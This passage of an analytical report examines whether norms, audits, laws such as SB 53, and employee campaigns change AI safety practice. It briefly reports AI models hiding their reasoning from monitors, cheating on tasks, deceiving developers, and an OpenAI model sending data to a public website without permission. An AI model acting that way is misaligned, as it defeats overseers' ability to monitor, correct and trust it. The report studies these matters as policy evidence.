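Following the rule may also fail to preserve what it is meant to protect. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning mainly for reasons other than breaches of the rule, including that training on their final answers also affects their reasoning. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

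### Why some norms held better than others

Checks affected the specific things that someone verified. NeurIPS could see whether a paper had an impact statement, and authors included statements. They changed the research itself only in the few cases where advisers read a paper closely and the authors needed their approval. OpenAI discovered its breaches once it had a system for finding them. But checks can't be the whole explanation, because many authors released code when doing so could no longer affect a decision.

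Norms seem to change practice more when they are easy to follow, but ease is clearly not enough. Reading the ACM code takes minutes and writing an impact statement takes not much longer, yet neither had much visible effect on decisions. Sharing code took little effort for academics who had already written it, but companies with secrets to protect had more to lose.

The difference may depend more on whether people can see a reason for the norm. *Reproducibility in NLP* reports that reviewers found the code useful in 1,315 reviews at NeurIPS in 2019, so its value was obvious to the people asking for it. The companies can see from Google's figures what happens when they score the reasoning. But nobody could point to a harm that an impact statement had prevented. The reasons behind the more successful norms were also partly selfish, since researchers want citations and developers want to know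 when a model is cheating on its tasks.

With so few cases, and several differences between them, it isn't possible to say which feature mattered most. Conferences could find out more easily than companies can. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that reviewers rerun the calculations behind a paper's main results, and timed five experienced reviewers doing this. A short script took about five minutes and a longer one up to an hour. A conference could assign such checks to a random half of its papers, tell those papers' authors in advance, and see whether they shared more code than the other authors.

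Such a trial would still leave out the hardest cases, which are companies' pledges about dangerous models. Those pledges may require a company to stop, whereas sharing code and leaving a model's reasoning alone rarely delay a product.

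## The view that tools, incentives and requirements change behavior first

Engineers rarely choose their own working conditions. Other people collect the data, pick the software and promise the launch date. People who hold the fifth view would change those conditions before trying to change anyone's mind. For example, if a safety test runs automatically whenever an engineer submits a model for release, the engineer doesn't have to remember the test or believe in it, though they may come to believe in it later. Software companies use the same idea when they ship products with the secure settings already switched on.

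The ranking by Albarracín and colleagues gives this view mixed support, because access ranked first among the social targets and legal sanctions ranked last. The ranking was mostly about individuals rather than companies.

### An experiment with 400 engineers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports the strongest test of this view on people who write AI code, a field experiment with about 400 machine learning engineers. Each engineer wrote an algorithm to predict people's math test scores from details like those on a job application. The engineers then applied their algorithms to the same 20,000 people, producing 8.2 million predictions.

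About four in five of the engineers were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. The bootcamp group averaged 1.2 years of work experience, and 31 percent of them had already worked as software engineers for a household-name company. The other engineers were freelancers the researchers hired online, who averaged nearly four years of experience.

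The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

| Group | Training data | Additional help |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Unrepresentative | None |
| Better data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Unrepresentative | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Reminder and guidance | Unrepresentative | The same reminder, and a short jargon-free paper on correcting for unrepresentative data |

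*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the plan that the two lead researchers registered in advance, describes the unrepresentative data as a "dataset of convenience" in which people fit stereotypes about who is good at math. An algorithm trained on such data can learn to predict lower scores for women than they really get. The plan also randomized incentives within each group. Students had to reach one of two accuracy levels to pass and could earn one of two amounts of extra credit for doing better. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses.

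The researchers could measure bias directly because they knew everyone's real test score. If an algorithm's predictions were right for men on average but 10 points too low for women, it was biased by 10 points. They also audited the algorithm by giving it two candidates who were identical except for gender, so any difference between its predictions had to come from gender.

Better data did the most to reduce bias. Two-thirds of its benefit came from the data itself. The other third came from the engineers, who spent more hours on their algorithms and responded more strongly to the incentives, although nobody had tried to persuade them to care more about fairness. Cowgill and colleagues' explanation is that an extra hour of work improves an algorithm more when the data are good.

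The reminder made predictions more accurate mainly by making them less scattered. Suppose a woman's true score is 250, and two engineers' algorithms predict 220 and 260. The predictions are wrong by 20 points on average, and their midpoint, 240, is 10 points too low. If a reminder makes both engineers more careful, the predictions might become 238 and 242, which are wrong by only 10 points on average. But their midpoint is still 10 points too low. An employer who checked only accuracy would think the reminder had worked, although the algorithms would underestimate women as much as before.

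Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced bias, but most of the group did not follow it and produced worse algorithms than the engineers who had only the reminder. The researchers had noted in their registered plan that programmers might ignore the techniques or apply them wrongly. They could randomize who received the guidance but not who understood it, so the success of those who understood it may partly reflect their ability.

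The experiment also included a psychological test of how strongly each engineer associated gender with careers. Engineers with less of this implicit bias did not write less biased code, and neither did women or members of minorities. This result fits the view that conditions matter more than attitudes, though not finding a difference doesn't prove there was none, and it is disputed how well tests of implicit bias predict behavior. The mix of engineers did matter. Two men's algorithms tended to make the same errors, so averaging the predictions of a man's algorithm and a woman's worked better than averaging those of two men's. A manager could get that improvement without changing either engineer's beliefs.

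The experiment measured behavior against a comparison group, which very little research on AI practitioners does. But its summary gives only the direction of each effect, not the size, so a company can't use it to estimate how much bias better data would remove. The engineers also received the better data for free, which made the setting easier than most jobs. At a company, someone has to pay for data that represent everyone, so changing the conditions may remove the need to persuade 400 engineers but still require persuading whoever controls the budget.

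### Documents that travel with data and models

Engineers who can't get better data can still find out what is wrong with the data they have. A datasheet is a standard document that describes a data set's purpose, collection method, contents and suitable uses. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems.

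Boyd gave 23 people who work with machine learning an invented assignment. A chain of jewelry stores wanted software to detect faces in its shops, and later to recognize repeat offenders and suspicious behavior. The sample of 171 photographs was deliberately unbalanced, with about 71 percent showing people who appeared to be men and 89 percent showing people who appeared to be white. The plan also threatened the privacy of shoppers and of the people in the photographs, and could lead to innocent people being punished. Only some participants had a datasheet. All of them thought aloud while working for about an hour on their own computers.

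Participants with a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often, and relied on it heavily to work out what a problem involved. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, which probably made both groups more alert than usual but doesn't explain the difference between them. Chance is a more serious concern, because there were only 23 participants. Another limitation is that Boyd measured noticing and understanding, and an engineer who notices a problem may still build the system.

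In practice the engineer may have no document to read. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) counted the documentation on Hugging Face in July 2022, when nobody had to provide much:

| Hosted on Hugging Face | Total | With documentation that was not empty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 55,280 | 21,902 | 40% |
| Data sets | 6,758 | 1,925 | 28% |

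The researchers then read several hundred of these documents and found that ethical considerations were the topic covered least often. A template makes documentation easier, but the people best placed to fill it in gain little from doing so, since the benefit goes to strangers who download the model later. Many of these models were probably student exercises or abandoned experiments, so the low shares may be weaker evidence about models that people rely on.

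### Time, staff and authority inside companies

Companies, unlike public websites, can make documentation part of someone's job. Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies suggests that many have started to. In studies from before about 2022, fairness testing mostly depended on a few enthusiasts or followed a public embarrassment, and some developers discovered bias by accident. Studies since 2023 describe specialist posts, established testing procedures, steering committees and compulsory checklists. Practitioners who were once unaware of the free software for measuring fairness now use and adapt it. At some companies, the quality of a person's documentation counts toward their performance targets.

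More than 120 of the studies in the same review report that practitioners lack the knowledge or training to do this work well, and more than 120 report that companies give it lower priority than building and launching products. More than 100 found the available tools and rules too abstract for the task at hand. These are counts of papers, not companies, so they show only that the complaints are widespread.

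Making a practice available is not enough if using it well takes skill, and a tool can even do harm if its users are untrained. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing which ones suited their system, then used the results to justify the model. Others deleted the column that recorded people's sex and assumed this had removed the bias, although an algorithm can often infer a person's sex from other details. The engineers who ignored the guidance in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem.

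The review contains some evidence that beliefs follow requirements. Practitioners in several interview studies said they first realized that responsible AI mattered when their company introduced a policy on it. Europeans were consistently more aware of the subject than others, and often traced this to the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Privacy came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, and it is also the concern with the most established law behind it. However, public worry about privacy could have produced both the law and the ranking, and people's memories of how they came to care about something are not very reliable.

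For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations, mostly in late 2019, about what had helped them in their responsible AI work. Eleven did the work on top of their official job, and 14 did it alone. Their employers usually acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press or a legal duty. Some practitioners used this pressure by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out about a problem.

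Interviewees at organizations that had made more progress credited changes in authority and routine. Teams had checks built into their normal workflow, and someone held them to what they had promised. Staff could take a problem to senior management or an internal review board. Some organizations had created roles spanning several product teams, where people often worked alongside the lawyers, and rewarded people for educating colleagues or investigating possible harms. But most interviewees said their employer judged them on work that brought in revenue, and several had trouble explaining in a performance review why they had spent time on anything else. At a workshop on the findings, several groups added that someone must be able to veto an AI system.

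These are the opinions of people who already wanted responsible AI to succeed, and Rakova and colleagues did not measure whether the enablers made any product safer. Interviewees are probably more reliable about the obstacles, which they had faced themselves. Their account also suggests that persuasion has limits, since many of them had been convinced for years and were still doing responsible AI work in their spare time.

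For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems for fighting human trafficking. They shared a cause, and many had strong ethical commitments, but their professions and institutions still affected which problems they recognized and which they could act on. As a result, some concerns became part of the system while others were narrowed or put off. For example, details in escort advertisements that developers treat as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. An investigator may regard this as an accuracy problem to fix later, while someone who supports survivors may think first of the people whom police will wrongly target. Both already think ethics matters, so teaching them that it does would not change much.

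### Grants that depend on a review

Universities have less control over their researchers than companies have over engineers, but researchers need money. Stanford University used this in its Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe after its first year. The review works in four steps:

1. Researchers who apply for a grant from a large AI institute at the university submit a short statement of the risks their project poses to society, and how its design will reduce them.
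2. The institute judges the proposals on merit as usual, and passes on those it wants to fund.
3. A panel of faculty from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and anthropology reads the statements. It can raise further risks, suggest collaborators and ask for changes.
4. When the panel is finished, it sends the institute a recommendation, and the institute releases the money.

The panel can recommend against a grant, but the institute makes the final decision. Because every applicant has to take part, the review reaches researchers who would never volunteer for an ethics workshop. This removes the self-selection that distorts most of the evidence on conversations and courses.

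In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers at least once on all six large proposals and on about 10 of the 35 small ones. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, research plans that didn't include affected people, harmful uses of the results, and unrepresentative data. In a survey afterward, 58 percent of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all respondents were willing to go through it again.

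The exchanges between the panel and researchers were observed, but the influence on design is self-reported. Researchers who hope for another grant from the same institute have some reason to be polite about its procedures, although Bernstein and colleagues had outsiders conduct the interviews. There was no comparison group, so some researchers might have made the same changes on their own. Still, the 58 percent figure is credible, partly because more respondents would presumably have said yes if they had only wanted to please.

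The timing probably helped, because Stanford's researchers could still choose different data or partners, while NeurIPS asked for impact statements after the research was finished. The chance of a reply from the panel may have mattered as much. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* notes that public funders in the United States, Britain and the European Union also ask applicants about the effects of their research. The funders' wording emphasizes benefits, which gives applicants little incentive to mention harms. When a British funder asked nanoscience researchers for a register of risks, most wrote about minor ones, such as laboratory safety. A Stanford applicant who did that could expect questions from the panel before receiving funding.

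### Legal duties in California and the European Union

Frontier AI companies face requirements from laws rather than from university grants. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the largest models, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them.

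Companies already did some of what SB 53 requires:

| Practice | Before SB 53 | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A public safety framework | Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024 | Large developers must publish one, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days |
| A safety report on each new model | Common but sometimes late. Google published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model's first, "experimental" release in March 2025 | Developers must publish a report by the time they release the model |
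| Reports of serious incidents to the state | Voluntary | Developers must report within 15 days of discovering the incident |

The leading companies wrote their frameworks before SB 53, so the law didn't cause them to do so. It turned a promise a company could quietly drop into one the state's attorney general can enforce. The law also clearly led to new documents. Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and OpenAI published its compliance document in May. Such documents can describe existing practice, though, so they aren't evidence that anyone ran a test they would otherwise have skipped.

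Simply comparing the months before and after January 2026 would overstate the law's effect if companies became more careful because their models had become more dangerous, or because of OpenAI's July incident. It would also understate the effect if companies had changed their practices before then in anticipation of the law. Deng and colleagues found that the prospect of regulation often leads companies to write policies and hire specialists before anyone can enforce a rule. European lawmakers were already negotiating duties for general-purpose models in 2023, when the first frameworks appeared, so the prospect of regulation may have influenced even those.

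Penalties probably explain little of any change in behavior so far. A violation of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million, far less than a company could lose by delaying a major model. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, but the European Commission could not impose them on developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. If the laws changed behavior before then, they probably did so by giving staff an argument for safety work. Practitioners in several studies in Deng's review said that citing legal risk was one of the best ways to get money and time for responsible AI, especially at companies with a strong compliance department. An engineer who wants two more weeks of testing can say that the law requires a report, which is easier to defend than a personal worry about catastrophe.

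The delay between a model's release and its safety report would be a good measure of the law's effect, because anyone can look up both dates. A shorter delay after January 2026 would be a change in observed behavior, and a sharp drop at that date would be hard to attribute to a gradual rise in concern. Comparing companies that signed the European code with those that refused, such as Meta, would be less informative, because companies chose whether to sign and the AI Act also binds those that refused.

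### Box-ticking, and the records it leaves

Critics of requirements expect companies to do the paperwork and carry on as before. The data scientists who completed assessment templates only when they had to are one example. Deng and colleagues call this "symbolic compliance" and found signs of it throughout their review. In finance, hiring and health care, where discrimination and privacy laws already apply, companies often formally required fairness testing but seldom assigned anyone with the skills to do it. Practitioners worried that a shortage of time and staff was reducing their work to ticking boxes.

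Deng and colleagues also point to an older precedent, in which US employers set up personnel departments and complaint procedures after the country banned discrimination at work. The legal scholar Lauren Edelman found that courts came to treat these procedures as evidence of good faith, even when employers had not changed how they treated employees. A requirement can therefore be worse than no requirement if it protects a company from blame for a problem it hasn't fixed.

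Defenders of requirements reply that even minimal compliance creates a record that others can check. People could count the empty documents on Hugging Face because the site had a standard place for them. Under SB 53, a company that publishes a framework and then ignores it has broken the law, whereas a company with no framework used to risk only criticism. A form filled in grudgingly can also be useful to a colleague, an auditor or a court years later.

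This reply is stronger when the record contains specific claims that could prove false, such as that the company ran a certain test on a certain date with a certain result, than when it contains only a statement that the company takes safety seriously. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend rules that make companies justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk they identified, rather than longer templates. Stanford's panel worked in roughly this way, since researchers had to explain to panelists, who could respond, how their design would reduce each risk.

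By that standard the new laws are a partial success. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. Companies can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must keep the full version for five years. The duty to report incidents mostly covers deaths, injuries and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. It may not cover incidents like the one in January, when an OpenAI model sent data to a public website without asking. The reports go to a state office, whose first public summary is due in 2027 and will not name the companies. Under the European code, companies send their full model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

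Outsiders can therefore check whether a company published a framework and whether its reports are consistent with that framework. They depend on regulators with access to the full records, or on employees who were there, to find out whether the company did what the reports describe.

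## The view that employees change companies from within

Employees often know whether their company ran a test, and they can object or leave if it didn't. People who hold this view think that gives employees more influence over safety practices than any outsider has. A frontier AI company depends on a small number of people with rare skills, and it could lose them to rivals if it ignores them. If this view is right, one committed researcher inside OpenAI matters more than dozens of persuaded academics, who can't delay a launch however worried they are.

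### Why companies might listen

Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, traces employees' power to the 2025 competition for researchers, which pushed pay for the most sought-after into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor said chief executives now have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep their best people.

Suppose a company has 2,000 technical staff, of whom only 30 can lead a large training run. If six of the 30 leave, and replacing each takes nine months, the company loses a fifth of its training leads for most of a year. Losing six of its other engineers would hardly affect the schedule.

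Employees can use this power most quietly by arguing in a design meeting or on the company's internal chat. They can also sign a collective statement, which makes it harder to single anyone out. They can criticize their employer publicly while still working there, or resign and explain why. Any of these can hurt hiring, because candidates may read the letter or the resignation post before choosing between offers. People who leave may also take their skills to a rival. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and now works at Anthropic.

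The evidence on whether employees change companies from within comes mostly from public campaigns. It probably misses much of what employees achieve, because the public rarely hears about it when, for example, an engineer persuades her manager to delay a release.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the company's employees showed how strong their position was. *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* (Abrams and Williams, 2023) reported that hundreds of them backed him. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. But they were not campaigning for safety. Some of the directors they helped remove were among the company's more cautious leaders, and many employees had expected to sell shares in a deal that the dismissal put at risk.

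### Project Maven and OpenAI's exit agreements

Google's staff won the best-known campaign of this kind, against the company's contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. On June 1 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract. A week later Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

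The evidence that the campaign influenced Google is unusually strong, because the cloud chief reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. The contract was also small by Google's standards, so giving it up meant losing little revenue. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, so the campaign changed what Google did more than what the military could do. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025.

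The dozen resignations were about 0.3 percent of the number who signed. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31 percent of researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, over lethal autonomous weapons. The comparison is rough, since Google said Maven was not for weapons use and backed down before others had to decide whether to leave.

At OpenAI in May 2024, the dispute was over employees' own freedom to speak. Vox reported that people leaving the company had to promise never to criticize it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back their shares, and it released most of them from the promise. This change was observable because former employees received letters they could show to others. The complaint was specific and the reversal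 was quick, so other explanations are unlikely, though the reversal also took leaked documents and a journalist.

Another complaint that month, about the priority and resources given to safety, achieved much less. Fortune (2024) described the departures of Leike, who said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and of Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher. Leike also said his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team. Staff got the company to drop an embarrassing contract term that it could easily give up, but they did not get it to give safety research more computing power.

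### Military limits and a political donation

Military use became an issue for employees again in February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. More than 100 Google employees asked their own company to adopt similar limits. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to refuse the same demands.

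On February 27, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said it contained the same two limits, but critics thought the wording left large gaps. A few days later he admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added explicit language on domestic surveillance.

The letter failed in its main aim, since OpenAI signed while Anthropic was still holding out. The added language may be a partial success, but customers were also canceling subscriptions in protest and lawyers outside the company were criticizing the text, so there is no way to tell how much the staff contributed. Outsiders also can't see whether the new wording changed how the Pentagon uses the models.

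The next dispute was about Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a US political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The group supports candidates who favor light regulation of AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given it $25 million, and the group had said they would give another $25 million in 2026. In May, employees questioned Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about the group.

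OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1, stated that no outside political group spoke for the company and that it had never donated to a super PAC. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed the statement for employees that day, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). Ten days later, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff in an internal message that he felt terrible about the distraction the political group he had funded had become for them, and that he had no plans to give more. The public learned of this only on September 30, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

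This is the best evidence of employee influence in 2026. Brockman wrote to the people who had complained, acknowledged the effect on them, and was not writing for anyone outside the company. The decision also came before the attack on Hugging Face in July, so that incident can't explain it. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, attributed the reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though it has an interest in claiming a victory.

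However, Brockman may have had doubts before the argument peaked, because Leading the Future had expected the money by the end of March, more than two months before his message. He said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. OpenAI employees said in July that they would pool $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, which was too late to have influenced him.

Those contributions are still useful evidence, because giving away money costs more than signing a letter. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI workers' political donations aligned with the positions of Anthropic, a direct competitor. The workers' campaign had only a limited effect on Leading the Future, which had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders and kept Brockman's first $25 million. In October, Leading the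 Future was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑* (in Chinese).

### The July statement

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on July 28, soon after the attack on Hugging Face. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic also officially endorsed it. Despite its size, the letter is hard to treat as pressure on executives who signed it, and the signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

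The statement may instead have made it easier for companies to coordinate. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no single company or country would stop alone. As with the joint paper on models' written reasoning, the list of names let executives see that senior people at rival companies were at least open to the idea.

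Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, linked the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to growing concern among staff. That is plausible, but the July incident or Astra's hacking ability would probably have justified OpenAI's August pause even without a letter.

### Coxon's resignation and the company heads

Jacob Coxon resigned on September 7 after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because rivals would be less careful.

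Coxon describes people at Anthropic who believe the arguments and keep building, which suggests that persuasion is not enough. He had been there only four months. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that competition would force it to cut corners. He said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still owned equity in OpenAI.

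Three of Coxon's former colleagues supported him publicly while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. If Marks is right, Anthropic's leaders probably already thought AI was dangerous without hearing it from their staff.

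On September 12, five days after the resignation, the heads of four leading companies endorsed a slower pace. Amodei published a 3,800-word essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and Elon Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

The order of events over the previous weeks helps to separate Coxon's influence from other causes:

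| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 28 | Employees and executives publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| August 21 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a model significantly more powerful than Astra |
| September 6 | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, supports voluntary slowing and binding rules |
| September 7 | Coxon resigns |
| September 9 | OpenAI endorses four more California bills |
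| September 12 | Four company heads endorse a slower pace |

Amodei had already signed the July statement, and Pachocki had called for slowing the day before Coxon resigned. The companies' leaders were already moving in this direction, so Coxon could not have started the shift, though he may have affected when they spoke and how strongly.

Another possible explanation for the companies' promises is political pressure. The midterm elections were less than two months away, data centers had become unpopular, and members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggests that promising restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their promises were a bid for favorable regulation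 or an election tactic.

Musk's support also suggests causes other than staff pressure. He had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, and his company, SpaceXAI, plays no part in Curi's account of staff rebellions. Employees could still have influenced him indirectly, if they influenced Amodei and Amodei's essay gave Musk a chance to express support.

Coxon probably contributed to the political pressure himself. Within about two days of his post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". But earlier warnings by researchers had much less effect. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post, which passed 100 million views within days, with similar ones. Leike's 2024 post had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril, and his post had about a million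 views after 48 hours.

Lichtenberg credits the difference mainly to timing. Polls began to find majority opposition to data centers in February and March, and by September 64 percent of respondents in one survey objected to building them quickly. Posts can also spread because they are already popular, so 100 million views don't make a warning more accurate. This is discouraging for an employee deciding whether to resign. Leike was far more senior than Coxon and said much the same thing, and neither could have known in advance how many people would listen.

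A resignation also removes a critic from the company. If the most worried researchers follow Coxon out, those who remain will be more comfortable with the pace, and their managers will hear fewer objections. The departures have to hurt the company enough to make up for the lost criticism, which is easier when several people leave together or a well-known one does.

### OpenAI's position on state laws

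Employees have claimed the most credit for changes in OpenAI's lobbying. They told Curi that they had helped move the company away from opposing regulation and candidates who favored it, and toward working with lawmakers in several states. OpenAI supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a bill on independent auditing in California. A company spokesperson said OpenAI had plenty of internal debate, but that its positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology.

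OpenAI's explanation for its August request on SB 53 is the stronger one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had once opposed the law and now wanted it to cover models still in training or testing. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor for incidents where a model could get past another organization's security and compromise confidential information. That nearly describes the attack on Hugging Face, which existing rules had not required anyone to disclose.

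The reasons for the September endorsements are less clear. In Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI backed four California bills on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, chatbots for young people, and screening synthetic DNA orders. Lehane wrote that the company had not endorsed some of them before and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. The post appeared two days after Coxon's resignation. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could influence only the governor's decision. About a week later, the company backed mandatory third-party reviews of AI systems, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

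OpenAI has a motive to credit its technology, since no company wants to look as if its staff control it, while employees have a motive to claim influence. People close to the companies also told Curi that executives were adapting to political backlash, and that they now regarded some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. One person close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. The complaint is useful evidence because the speaker disliked the researchers' influence, but the speaker was anonymous, and a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

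These explanations can all be partly true. Researchers see a new model's abilities before most executives do, so a company that seems to be responding to its technology may be responding to what its researchers tell it. A better test would compare the bills OpenAI's employees campaigned for with bills on which they had no strong opinion. If OpenAI changed its position equally often on both, the campaigns probably made little difference.

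### Policy positions and engineering practice

None of these lobbying changes is a safety practice. Endorsing an audit bill doesn't mean anyone has audited a model, and the bill may never become law. Lehane's post does list engineering changes. OpenAI tightened isolation and monitoring after the July incident, and it required an alignment evaluation before Astra could be used more widely inside the company.

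By OpenAI's account, those are changes to practice, but no employee campaign had publicly demanded them. The July incident and Astra's abilities explain them better. Safety researchers at OpenAI presumably designed these controls and may have argued for them long before July. If so, the incident let them win an argument they had been losing, and both contributed to the changes. Outsiders would need internal records to know whether this happened.

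OpenAI's practices also moved the other way, or did not change. It began training its more powerful model ten days after announcing a broad slowdown and a month after endorsing the July statement. Five days after Lehane's post, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments that it had committed to publish, including on loss of control. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Nolan had written days earlier that the sale was already slipping toward 2027, so the delay may have been less of a sacrifice than it sounds.

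Employees may influence a company's public positions more easily than its internal safety practices because the positions are easier to check. Anyone at OpenAI can check whether the company endorsed a bill, but few can check whether another team monitored a training run properly, and fewer still could say publicly what they found without revealing confidential information.

### Firings and fears

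OpenAI had seemed to tolerate a lot of criticism. On September 10 Mikita Balesni, a researcher there, wrote that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. The next day Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. The two had led the joint paper on preserving models' written reasoning.

On October 1, OpenAI said it had fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures. The Wall Street Journal identified them as Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, according to *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (The Straits Times, 2026), but OpenAI did not confirm the names. All three had posted regularly about AI safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that they were accused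 of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

It is unclear from the public evidence whether OpenAI would have treated less outspoken employees the same way. Companies have good reasons to protect details of their models, and OpenAI did not fire the three when they first criticized it. But whatever the motive, the firings give colleagues a reason to be more careful. They have learned that they can be fired for sharing the evidence behind an alarming opinion, even if they are allowed to state the opinion.

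California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers inside the company. It gives no similar protection to employees who report to a private research group, even though such groups often have more technical expertise than a regulator.

In late November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. After months of open dissent, many of the people with the most leverage were still alarmed. This doesn't prove the dissent achieved nothing, because the models had also grown more capable. Anthropic announced its training delay a few days later, but it was probably discussing such a large decision before the report came out.

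Even elite researchers may not keep their leverage for long. Lehane wrote that AI agents could already do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. The more of this work a company can automate, the less it loses when a researcher quits. Employees' shares also tie them to the company's success. Anthropic is preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so a slowdown could cost its staff a great deal of money.

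### Engineers with less power

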